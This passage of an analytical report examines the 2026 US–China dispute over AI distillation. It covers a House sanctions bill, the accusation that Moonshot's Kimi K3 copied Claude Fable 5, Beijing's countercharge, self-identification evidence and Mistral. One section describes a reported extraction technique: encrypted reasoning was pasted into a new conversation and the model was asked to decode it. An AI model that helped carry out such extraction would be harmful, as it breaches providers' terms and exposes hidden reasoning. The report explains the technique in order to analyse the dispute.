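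Distillation overlaps with issues the two governments were already negotiating. IAPS expected export controls to be on the agenda for Trump's visit, and a developer still needs chips to train a large model on the outputs of American models. The main reports on the September advisory did not mention any understanding between the two leaders about distillation, and they described a dispute that was still getting worse.

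### Beijing's replies

China rejected the accusations each time. In April, its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

Two ministries in Beijing replied on 9 September, the day after the advisory. The foreign ministry's answer was mild, but the commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures. *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, presented the response as China hitting back before planned talks between Trump and Xi.

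The difference fits the ministries' jobs. The foreign ministry prepares meetings between leaders and had reason to keep the dispute from spoiling one. The commerce ministry administers China's export controls, including those on rare earths, the metals American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It had tightened those controls during the 2025 trade dispute, so American officials had reason to take its threat seriously. Together, the two replies warned Washington against sanctions while leaving room for the meeting to go ahead.

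### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The House bill of April, H.R. 8283, would create a formal procedure for assessing the accusations. The executive branch would have 180 days from the bill becoming law to determine which foreign organisations had extracted capabilities from American frontier models, and which had supplied the fraudulent accounts. Officials would also have to record any help from foreign governments, describe the distillers' methods and assess the economic and security damage. They would report to Congress 30 days later, then provide annual updates for three years.

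The government would publish the names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The bill provides for two kinds of penalty:

- **Entity List.** A committee of officials from several departments would have to vote on whether to add each company, along with certain majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List.
- **Frozen assets.** The president could block a company's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions. He would not have to.

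The bill also requires a plan for working with allies, published advice on defences, and a confidential channel through which companies could report distillation to the government. It does not provide for companies to share information with one another, although NSTM-4 promised to help them do so.

The government already has most of the powers it would need to punish distillers. The bill would add a requirement to investigate and publish findings, including on the role distillation plays in each lab's development. This could provide evidence that the advisory lacks. Some of that evidence would probably remain classified, but a regular report with a consistent method would be easier to examine than occasional statements by officials and the companies that say they are the victims.

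Supporters and sceptics disagree about whether the president should have discretion over sanctions. Just Security argues that discretion gives him leverage, since he can offer to withhold sanctions if a company stops copying. Sceptics point to a long history of weak American responses to Chinese copying. The reported decision not to list DeepSeek supports their concern, because a president who can postpone penalties for the sake of a summit may keep postponing them. Mandatory sanctions would prevent that but would leave him with less to offer in return for better behaviour.

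American companies would bear some of the burden. Cloud providers would have to check whether their customers were connected to a listed company. Blocking sanctions could disrupt payments, hosting and licences, and would raise difficult questions for American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Sanctions on named companies might miss other Chinese labs that learn from those companies' published models and methods.

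Congress continued to work on the issue in the autumn with a separate bipartisan bill, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to write guidance on countering foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation, because it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead.

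The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded in a report of 20 November that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities extracted from American models. But the committee was at least as concerned about Americans' use of Chinese models, which it compared to the spread of cheap network equipment from Huawei. Only about one of the report's roughly 12 pages of recommendations covers punishing distillers. The report has a classified annex, so members of Congress may have seen evidence that the public has not.

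In mid-November, Hansen (2026) urged Congress to pass H.R. 8283, which had not yet passed. She argued in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that the bill would give the United States more time to develop AI safely. That would be true only if the penalties slowed Chinese developers substantially and American companies used the extra time for safety.

H.R. 8283 had not become law by early December, and its best remaining chance was the annual defence bill, to which Congress often attaches other legislation. The text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has nine divisions, including ones on the State Department, intelligence, water projects and forests. None is devoted to distillation or export controls, though a broader division could contain such measures. Unless Congress passes H.R. 8283, alone or within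 another bill, before the session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

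## Moonshot's Kimi K3, July 2026

In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3. This accusation is narrower than most of the government's others, which cover several companies and long periods. Because it names both models, outsiders can check whether the timing is plausible.

### The model and its results

Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July and began selling access the same day. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time.

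According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), changes in design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning computing power into ability. One change concerns attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so long texts take a lot of computing power. In 69 of its 93 layers, K3 instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. Moonshot had planned this for K3 long before Fable 5 came out. TMTPost's *China’s Moonshot AI Unveils Kimi K2 Thinking* mentioned the plan when the company released K2 Thinking in November 2025.

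Moonshot published these results, among many others:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (programming) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| FrontierSWE (programming) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 |
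| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist knowledge, no tools) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |

Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". Independent rankings in July placed it close behind them. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a paper that compares Chinese and other open models, lists an Epoch AI score of 157.4 for K3. This is about six points above Moonshot's April model, K2.6, and the highest of any Chinese model on the list.

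### The reaction in the United States

Many in the industry had expected to wait longer for a Chinese model this good. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought it would take another six months and that Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% the day after the launch, but investors were already selling chip shares. Nvidia was down only 1.2% that afternoon, compared with the 17% it lost after DeepSeek released R1.

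The fall may have been milder partly because K3 was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, less than a third of Fable 5's $50 but about 17 times what DeepSeek charged for V4. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek, did not price its model as a discount substitute.

Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that some users were unimpressed and accused Chinese developers of "benchmaxxing", or training models to score well on standard tests at the expense of ordinary use. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, disagreed. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he called K3 "a true frontier model" and estimated that it had cut the Chinese lag to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

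### The copying claim

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on X of large-scale, covert distillation of American models, including Fable 5. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property". *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's answers.

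In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that several AI researchers called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright point affects whether distillation is illegal, not whether Moonshot did it. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, made a more relevant objection, writing that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. He joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS."

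Xian's dates are incomplete. Fable 5 first became available in June, and K3 appeared on July 16, according to Lambert and press reports from that day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department uses export controls to force its withdrawal |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins to restore access |
| 16 July | Moonshot unveils K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot |
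| 27 July | Moonshot releases K3's weights |

The June launch date comes from Anthropic's announcement, and the withdrawal date comes from an October analysis in Lawfare. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a 30 June notice in which Anthropic wrote that the controls had ended and that it would start restoring access the next day. Moonshot could therefore have queried Fable for about three days in June and 15 in July before K3's launch.

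### What Moonshot could have done in the time

Xian is right that Moonshot could not have built all of K3 in 15 days. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Suppose, for illustration, that Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

Ten thousand GB300s, the most advanced Nvidia chips in this dispute, might each sustain 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, training K3 would take about 22 days, not counting any post-training.

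But Moonshot could have trained the base model on ordinary text in the spring and added Fable's answers only during post-training, which takes far less computation. Training K3 once on 4.3 billion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1, would take about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations, or 45 minutes on a thousand of the same chips.

Moonshot could also have collected the answers quickly. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot between May and July, an average of about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have gathered about 800,000 answers, as many as DeepSeek used, in a little over three days. But Anthropic's figure covers all Claude models, and its September report describes no attempt by Moonshot to distil Fable.

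The order of K3's training is a harder constraint. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the technical report, Moonshot first fine-tuned the model on examples, then used reinforcement learning to train nine specialised versions, and finally combined their skills in one model. Fable's answers would have been most useful as examples in the first step, but Moonshot would then have had to repeat the reinforcement learning, which can easily take weeks for a model this large. Answers collected in June would have left about five weeks for this, and those collected in July two weeks at most. A short final round of training on Fable's answers was possible even in July, but it would probably have changed K3's style and way of working more than its ability to solve hard problems.

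Lambert doubted that the timelines matched. The weekend before Kratsios's post, he had written that unauthorised distillation could have contributed "at most to a relatively small degree", because K3's strength came from improvements in data, design and scale. Lambert had visited Moonshot and admired its staff, and he was judging by the results and published design, not the training data. In *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents*, however, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that distillation from Claude, "likely largely from Fable", clearly contributed to K3's strength but explained nowhere near all of it. He based this partly on motive, reasoning that Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little.

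Kratsios may also have been right that Moonshot used distillation but wrong about which model it distilled. Anthropic accused Moonshot in February of distilling earlier Claude models, and Moonshot would have had months to use those models' answers in K3. The timing of Fable's release does not rebut that accusation.

Moonshot was still working on K3 when it unveiled the model, and had 11 more days before it released the weights. At first K3 ran only at maximum effort, with faster modes to follow. But customers and testing firms were using it from the first day, so anything Moonshot added later cannot explain the results that alarmed Washington.

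Some of Moonshot's contact with Fable may have been benchmark testing. The launch post compares Kimi K3 with Fable on tests that Moonshot wrote, so someone must have run those tests on Fable between 9 June and 16 July. Moonshot says a third party did this for one comparison. Anthropic could have seen such requests as automated traffic connected with Moonshot, though testing would not account for millions of exchanges.

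Fable could therefore have contributed to K3 late in its development, but it was very unlikely to be the source of most of K3's ability.

### The chip claim

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers containing GB300s and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the United States bars companies from selling to Chinese firms, as Stan reported in *White House* (2026). American officials had been examining for months whether companies were using a loophole to send advanced chips to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries.

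Export controls mainly govern where chips go and who receives them, so buying restricted servers would be a clearer breach than renting time on servers that a Thai company had bought lawfully. In the words Stan quotes, Kratsios gave no number of chips and no dates. A few racks could run experiments or serve some customers, while training K3 from scratch would take thousands of chips. Kratsios also said "likely", so the purpose was an inference.

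K3's size makes the claim plausible. It has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so Moonshot probably needed much more computing power to train it. Lambert had heard that Chinese labs were getting useful amounts of computing power by skirting the export controls. An analyst quoted by Morningstar said that to run well, K3 needed GB200 or GB300 systems, which cost $4 million to $6 million a rack. Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 linked chips.

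None of this shows which chips Moonshot used to train K3. The weights are public, so customers can run them on GB300s that Moonshot never used, and Huawei also sells large systems of linked chips. Moonshot's launch post mentions tests on another vendor's chips and on Nvidia's H200, which Chinese customers with approval could buy after December 2025.

Xian's joke did not address the chips. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips in China, argued that Washington should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, but his argument does not settle where Moonshot got its servers. The US government could support the claim about the chips more easily than the one about copying, because shipping records, serial numbers and data-centre contracts can show where a chip went, while no comparable evidence shows what a developer did with a model's answer.

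If Moonshot had thousands of GB300s, it had less need to copy, and K3's success would be stronger evidence of weak enforcement of the chip controls than of distillation.

### Sanctions and the dispute over open models

By 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had also threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Bada (2026), in *Kimi a-t-il copié Anthropic ?*, objected that the accusation against Moonshot came from only one side and held up poorly under technical examination. The threat was still serious, because blocking sanctions would generally bar Americans from doing business with Moonshot and could deter investors before its planned Hong Kong listing.

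Moonshot released the weights anyway on 27 July, the same day Beijing responded to Washington with its own accusation. Sanctions could not remove the copies people had already downloaded, but they could affect American companies that host K3. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially (Willison, 2026), and sanctions could make such an agreement illegal. Seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter when Willison wrote.

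The US government had considered restrictions before. Axios, quoted by Lambert, reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to the Entity List and officials drafted rules against Chinese open-source models. The White House also considered making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

K3 intensified an argument among Americans over whether such restrictions were wise. Dean Ball of OpenAI personally supports open models but called them "inherently decelerationist". If customers can get nearly the same ability from an open model, closed developers earn less and have less to spend on their next model. Investors will also value those developers lower and give them less money. Ball compared the eventual outcome to "AI communism", which angered supporters of open models.

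Lambert accepted Ball's economic argument but welcomed the result, because cheaper models would spread AI more widely and leave less power with a few companies. Some American businesses were already using Kimi models. The coding company Cursor had acknowledged in March that one of its products ran on an earlier Kimi model, and DoorDash was moving simpler work to Kimi. One observer quoted in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) argued that the heads of American labs would hardly lobby against open models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat.

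On security, Lambert warned that restrictions would leave Americans with models that had safeguards while attackers elsewhere used Chinese ones to probe American defences. But he thought it safer for the most capable closed models to stay several months ahead of open ones. A ban would do little to preserve that lead unless it slowed Chinese developers.

Moonshot had a practical reason to publish K3's weights regardless of what Washington did. After the launch, it ran so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve the model on their own chips.

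### OpenAI's accusation of 30 September

On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of a campaign in July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models using a new method, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

OpenAI gives some customers the model's reasoning in encrypted form. Their software cannot read it but can send it back with a later request so that the model continues from where it stopped. The distillers copied this encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and asked the model to write it out as plain text. They did not break the encryption or enter OpenAI's databases. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) adds that outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August and that OpenAI has since fixed it.

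Sokhansanj thought a trade-secret claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained hidden reasoning. OpenAI now said they had, although it described the conduct as a breach of its terms of service.

The amount of data was small. OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. If each prompt produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 80 million, some 2% of what DeepSeek used to distil R1. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign.

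The campaign peaked more than a week after K3's launch and only two days before Moonshot released the weights, so most of the data would have been useful only for a later model. If OpenAI is right about who was responsible, people working for Moonshot increased their efforts just after Kratsios publicly accused the company.

OpenAI's attribution of the activity to Moonshot is weaker than its account of the method. It blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster", but was unsure whether all the activity was connected. It published no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply. Nvidia, which was not a party to the dispute, called the alleged conduct "competition", according to Qué!'s *OpenAI acusa a Kimi de destilación* (2026).

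## Beijing's charge that American firms distil Chinese models

On 27 July 2026 China's commerce ministry accused American companies of distilling Chinese models. Five days earlier, the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, and Washington was threatening sanctions. The ministry's charge is partly true, because American developers train on the answers of Chinese models. But the known cases involve models that their owners had published for others to use.

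### What the ministry said

In its English text, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) wrote, "It is understood that many U.S. AI companies have distilled Chinese models". It did not name the companies, the models or its source, and it gave no dates, figures or description of how the companies had done it.

The ministry said that the American accusations had no factual or legal basis, applied "double standards" and were typical "AI hegemonism". Chinese officials have used "hegemonism" since the Cold War to mean a great power's domination of weaker countries. Here the ministry meant that Washington wanted to punish Chinese firms for something American firms also did. On the same day the ministry protested against a new 12.5% American tariff on Chinese goods, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), so the statement on AI was part of a wider trade dispute.

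The ministry gave no evidence and instead cited Americans who opposed restrictions. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* reports that almost 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, had asked the Trump administration not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a ban would put hundreds of start-ups out of business and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

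The ministry also mentioned large multinationals that had called distillation a common technique. It may have meant the 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, that signed an open letter defending open-weight models (Lichtenberg, 2026). Even OpenAI, which had accused Chinese developers, did not back a ban. Its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026). These statements show that American companies want to use Chinese models, but not that they have distilled them.

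The ministry defended the Chinese developers by pointing out that they had released their models very soon after the leading American ones, which left little time for copying. That limits how much Kimi K3 could have learned from Fable, but not from older Claude models. The ministry also said that some Chinese models were ahead in areas such as front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. That was true of K3's web design, but it does not rule out distillation, because a student model can outperform its teacher at a particular task if its developer adds reinforcement learning.

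CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. These positions are in tension, since it would be odd if Chinese developers alone had refrained from a technique that their government considers normal. The ministry's September reply was more consistent because it concentrated on defending distillation as common practice. In it, the ministry also said that some American companies "have disclosed" distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua.

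### Nvidia, Meta and Cursor

Some American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. Nvidia wrote in documentation published in 2025 that it had trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 and on answers from Qwen models, which is distillation in the full sense. DeepSeek had published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation.

Meta is the largest American developer in a similar position. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* described Meta's plans for a new model, code-named Avocado, citing people who would not speak publicly. According to a summary of the report in The Decoder's *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, Meta's team was training it with the help of the open-weight model families Gemma from Google, gpt-oss from OpenAI and Qwen from Alibaba.

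Meta released Avocado in April 2026 as Muse Spark and kept its weights private. Quartz (2026) reported that a Meta spokesperson said the company, like others in the industry, used distillation to learn from "openly available AI models". Meta did not name Qwen, but its statement and Bloomberg's report together make it likely that Meta distilled a Chinese model.

Whether Meta needed Alibaba's permission depends on which Qwen model it used. Alibaba has released most of its recent open-weight models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that does not restrict training on a model's answers. But some older Qwen models have a licence that requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask Alibaba before using them commercially. Under the same licence, developers who train a model on Qwen's answers and then offer it to others must credit Qwen. Both conditions would have applied to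 Meta, which has billions of users.

The coding company Cursor built directly on a Chinese model, so it had no need to imitate the model's answers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company compared several base models and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor then continued training Kimi on a large collection of text, mostly code, and afterwards used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

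The report does describe one use of distillation. To make the model faster, Cursor added layers that predict several tokens at once. It trained them to match the probabilities of the main model, which by then was Cursor's modified version of Kimi.

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Kimi's share of the computing power does not measure its share of the ability, because the later training relied on language and knowledge that Kimi already had. Still, Cursor did much more than relabel Kimi. Cursor reports that reinforcement learning increased both the model's average success and the range of problems it could solve at least once in several attempts.

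Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, a developer discovered within hours that Composer 2 was built on Kimi by intercepting requests from Cursor's software that contained the underlying model's name. Cursor then acknowledged using Kimi.

The omission may have breached Kimi K2.5's licence. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) explains that a company must credit the model if it earns more than $20 million a month or has more than 100 million monthly users. Cursor had said in November 2025 that its annual revenue exceeded $1 billion, or more than $80 million a month. But Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), and said that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership". A separate agreement of this kind could have waived the requirement to credit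 the model.

Many smaller companies probably build on Chinese models too. Developers have downloaded Qwen models 3 billion times and made more than 300,000 derivatives of them, according to Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). Those figures are worldwide, and the downloads include repeated and automated ones.

A letter published by Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. This is probably too high. Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave a similar figure in 2025, but only for start-ups that used open models, a minority of those he saw. In any case, a start-up that runs Qwen to answer customers' questions is not distilling it. The ministry's word "many" plausibly describes the companies that use Chinese models, but there is public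 evidence of distillation by only a few.

### When a model gives the wrong name

People on both sides of the dispute have also cited as evidence the names models give when asked who they are. Some Claude models have called themselves Qwen or DeepSeek, most often in reply to questions in Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi has repeatedly called itself Claude. Some argue that if Kimi's answers show that Moonshot distilled Claude, then Claude's answers show that Anthropic distilled Chinese models.

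A model has no record of who trained it. When a user asks for its name, it gives the answer that its training and instructions make most likely. Developers usually supply the right name in hidden instructions, but someone who tests a model through its API may leave these out, and the answer then depends more on the training text. Chinese web pages contain many conversations with Qwen and DeepSeek, so a question in Chinese makes those names more likely even without distillation.

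The test conditions can also mislead. A reseller may add hidden instructions or supply a different model from the one it advertises. A leading question such as "Are you Qwen?" makes a yes more likely. People who ask a model its name hundreds of times tend to publish the one strange answer.

A model calling itself Qwen is weaker evidence of distillation if models that weren't distilled from Qwen often do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of models trained on Qwen's answers sometimes call themselves Qwen, and that 40% of other models do too. An investigator who thought there was a 10% chance that a model was distilled from Qwen should raise that estimate only to about 14% after the model calls itself Qwen. If only 2% of other models did so, the estimate should rise to about 77%.

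A model is therefore more suspect if it gives the same wrong name consistently, in several languages and in reply to neutral questions, than if it does so occasionally in one language. By that standard, the evidence against Moonshot is stronger than the evidence against Anthropic. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 has called itself Claude in reply to a simple English greeting, and when it gives a wrong name, that name is nearly always Claude.

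Consistency still does not prove unauthorised distillation, because Moonshot could have trained on conversations with Claude that other people had published. Models that misidentify themselves also usually name an American developer. When *STEMMA* (2026) pressed a range of models to misidentify themselves, most of the wrong answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A model that calls itself by another model's name has sometimes been trained on that model's answers. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for example, occasionally call themselves Qwen, and Nvidia did train on Qwen's answers, though outsiders know this from Nvidia's documentation rather than from the models' replies. A model that gives its own name correctly may still have been distilled, since a developer can use a simple search to delete the teacher model's name from the training data.

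A better test ignores what a model calls itself. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model from its one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". Most models give the same popular answers, but each also repeatedly gives a few unusual ones. The researchers counted how often each of 94 known models gave each answer, then compared an unidentified model's answers with those counts. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. They also tested 96 commercial services, of which 92 supplied the model they advertised and one supplied a different model.

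The same method can help a buyer check whether a company derived its model from another developer's. It could have exposed a case like Composer 2 without anyone intercepting Cursor's requests. But similar answers would not show whether the company had permission, and the ministry published no comparison of answers for any American model.

### How far the countercharge mirrors the American one

Much of the argument about double standards confuses different kinds of borrowing. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, correctly writes that borrowing "goes both ways" because prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, but the American complaint is about unauthorised distillation. The table separates the acts by whether the model's owner allowed them.

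| Act | American companies and Chinese models | Chinese companies and American models |
|---|---|---|
| Building on open weights, or training on their answers, as the licence allows | Nvidia (R1 and Qwen); Cursor (Kimi K2.5), if its agreement covered the missing credit; probably Meta (Qwen) | Moonshot (gpt-oss-20b), according to US agencies |
| Using open weights in breach of the licence | Possibly Cursor at launch; possibly Meta, depending on the Qwen model | Not part of the main accusations |
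| Distilling a closed service against its terms | No case cited by the ministry | The main accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and others |

(Using a rival's published design, as Mistral has done with DeepSeek's, is different again, because it takes neither weights nor answers.)

The countercharge would match the American one only if an American company had used false accounts to collect answers from a closed Chinese service, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, against Alibaba's terms. Neither Meta's conduct nor Cursor's fits that description. DeepSeek could hardly make this complaint about its own service, because when it released R1 it allowed paying customers to train other models on the service's answers.

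American officials have themselves blurred the difference by saying they distinguish legitimate distillation from large-scale extraction that amounts to theft (The Express Tribune, 2026). If scale were the test, Nvidia's and Meta's distillation might also count as theft, since a company can generate as many answers as it likes from open weights. Permission is a clearer test, because a provider's terms can prohibit even a small, secret campaign and allow a huge public one.

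The ministry's lack of figures is also only limited evidence against its charge. Anthropic can count exchanges because customers send their prompts to its servers. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights has no record of what an American company does with the model on its own machines. But Chinese companies do have records for the services they host, and could have published evidence if an American company had distilled their models through them.

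The remaining complaint is about reciprocity. American companies may learn freely from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their best models' answers. A Chinese developer might reasonably find that unfair, but the Chinese companies made their own commercial decision to publish the weights.

### How China guards its own technology

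The Chinese government also restricts the transfer of AI technology, mainly through export licences and control over foreign takeovers. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms of the kind TikTok uses to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's American business.

Beijing went further when it blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up whose AI agent carries out tasks such as research and data analysis. Manus's Chinese founders had moved the company from China to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced the purchase that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the country's rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In late April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase after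 a security review and told the parties to cancel it.

The order came days after the White House memo on distillation, but it was not simply retaliation, because the review had begun three months earlier. Manus's agent ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, so Beijing probably cared more about keeping the company's engineers and know-how than about protecting a Chinese model. It may also have wanted to discourage other founders from moving abroad and selling to Americans. On 21 July, the day before the White House accused Moonshot, the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was consulting companies on ways to stop the West acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups.

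On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need licences to deploy restricted models overseas. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. The United States gives similar security reasons for its chip controls and its reviews of foreign takeovers. Beijing can object to how Washington uses these powers, but not to the principle that a government may withhold technology.

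The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs, so it would not stop an American company from buying answers from a Chinese service and training on them. This omission is consistent with Beijing's claim that distillation is an ordinary commercial matter. A Chinese provider that objected would have to rely on its own terms or on the law against unfair competition.

American companies that rely on Chinese open-weight models would keep the ones they already have, because the draft exempts technology that developers have already made public. It proposes a simplified licensing procedure for future open-source exports, which could let Beijing delay or refuse the release of a particularly capable model. The proposal already has some effect, because companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list comes into force, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's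 New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

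## Mistral and the European claims

In August 2025 a former employee of Mistral, Europe's one contender at the frontier, reportedly alleged that the company had secretly distilled DeepSeek. A few months later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, reportedly claimed that DeepSeek had built on Mistral's design. Even if true, neither claim describes unauthorised distillation, because each company had published what the other supposedly used.

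### The accusation against Mistral

The accusation against Mistral is known only second-hand. According to *European OpenAI Faces Backlash Over Alleged DeepSeek Distillation and Fabrication*, an online article of doubtful reliability, a departing employee alleged in an email to her colleagues that Mistral had distilled its latest model from DeepSeek, presented it as a success for its own reinforcement learning, and distorted benchmark results. OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025) gives much the same account, but it is an AI-generated summary and does not independently confirm it.

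Mistral had made such a claim in June 2025 about Magistral, its first reasoning model. Its researchers wrote that they had relied "solely on our own models and infrastructure". They reported that reinforcement learning had raised the larger version's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems from 26.8% to 73.6%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had made a similar gain without a teacher model, so Mistral's result is plausible. But Mistral's paper also describes a separate experiment in which the researchers first trained a model on published reasoning traces from R1. If the employee meant Magistral, the dispute is about whether Mistral also used those traces to train the model it released.

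DeepSeek would have had no grounds for complaint, since R1's licence expressly allows distillation. Mistral's customers and investors might have had grounds, because a company that can do its own reinforcement learning is worth more than one that imitates a free model. ASML invested in Mistral the following month.

People who believed the accusation pointed to a comparison of word frequencies by Sam Paech, who runs EQ-Bench, a set of writing tests for AI models. Paech has each model write many stories, then builds a profile of the words it most overuses, measured by the ratio of their frequency in the model's text to their frequency in human text. He compares the profiles with software that biologists use to draw family trees, treating each word as an inherited trait. Mistral Small 3.2, released in June 2025, reportedly came out close to the version of DeepSeek's V3 released that March.

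This is better evidence than a model giving the wrong name, because it draws on many word choices, but it does not show how the resemblance arose. Mistral could have trained on DeepSeek's answers, or on a public dataset that someone else had made with them. Both companies could also have trained on a third model's answers, which is plausible because Paech's method placed DeepSeek's own R1 update of May 2025 close to Google's Gemini. The frequent use of certain words in stories is also weak evidence of where a model's mathematical ability came from, which was the subject of the allegation about reinforcement learning.

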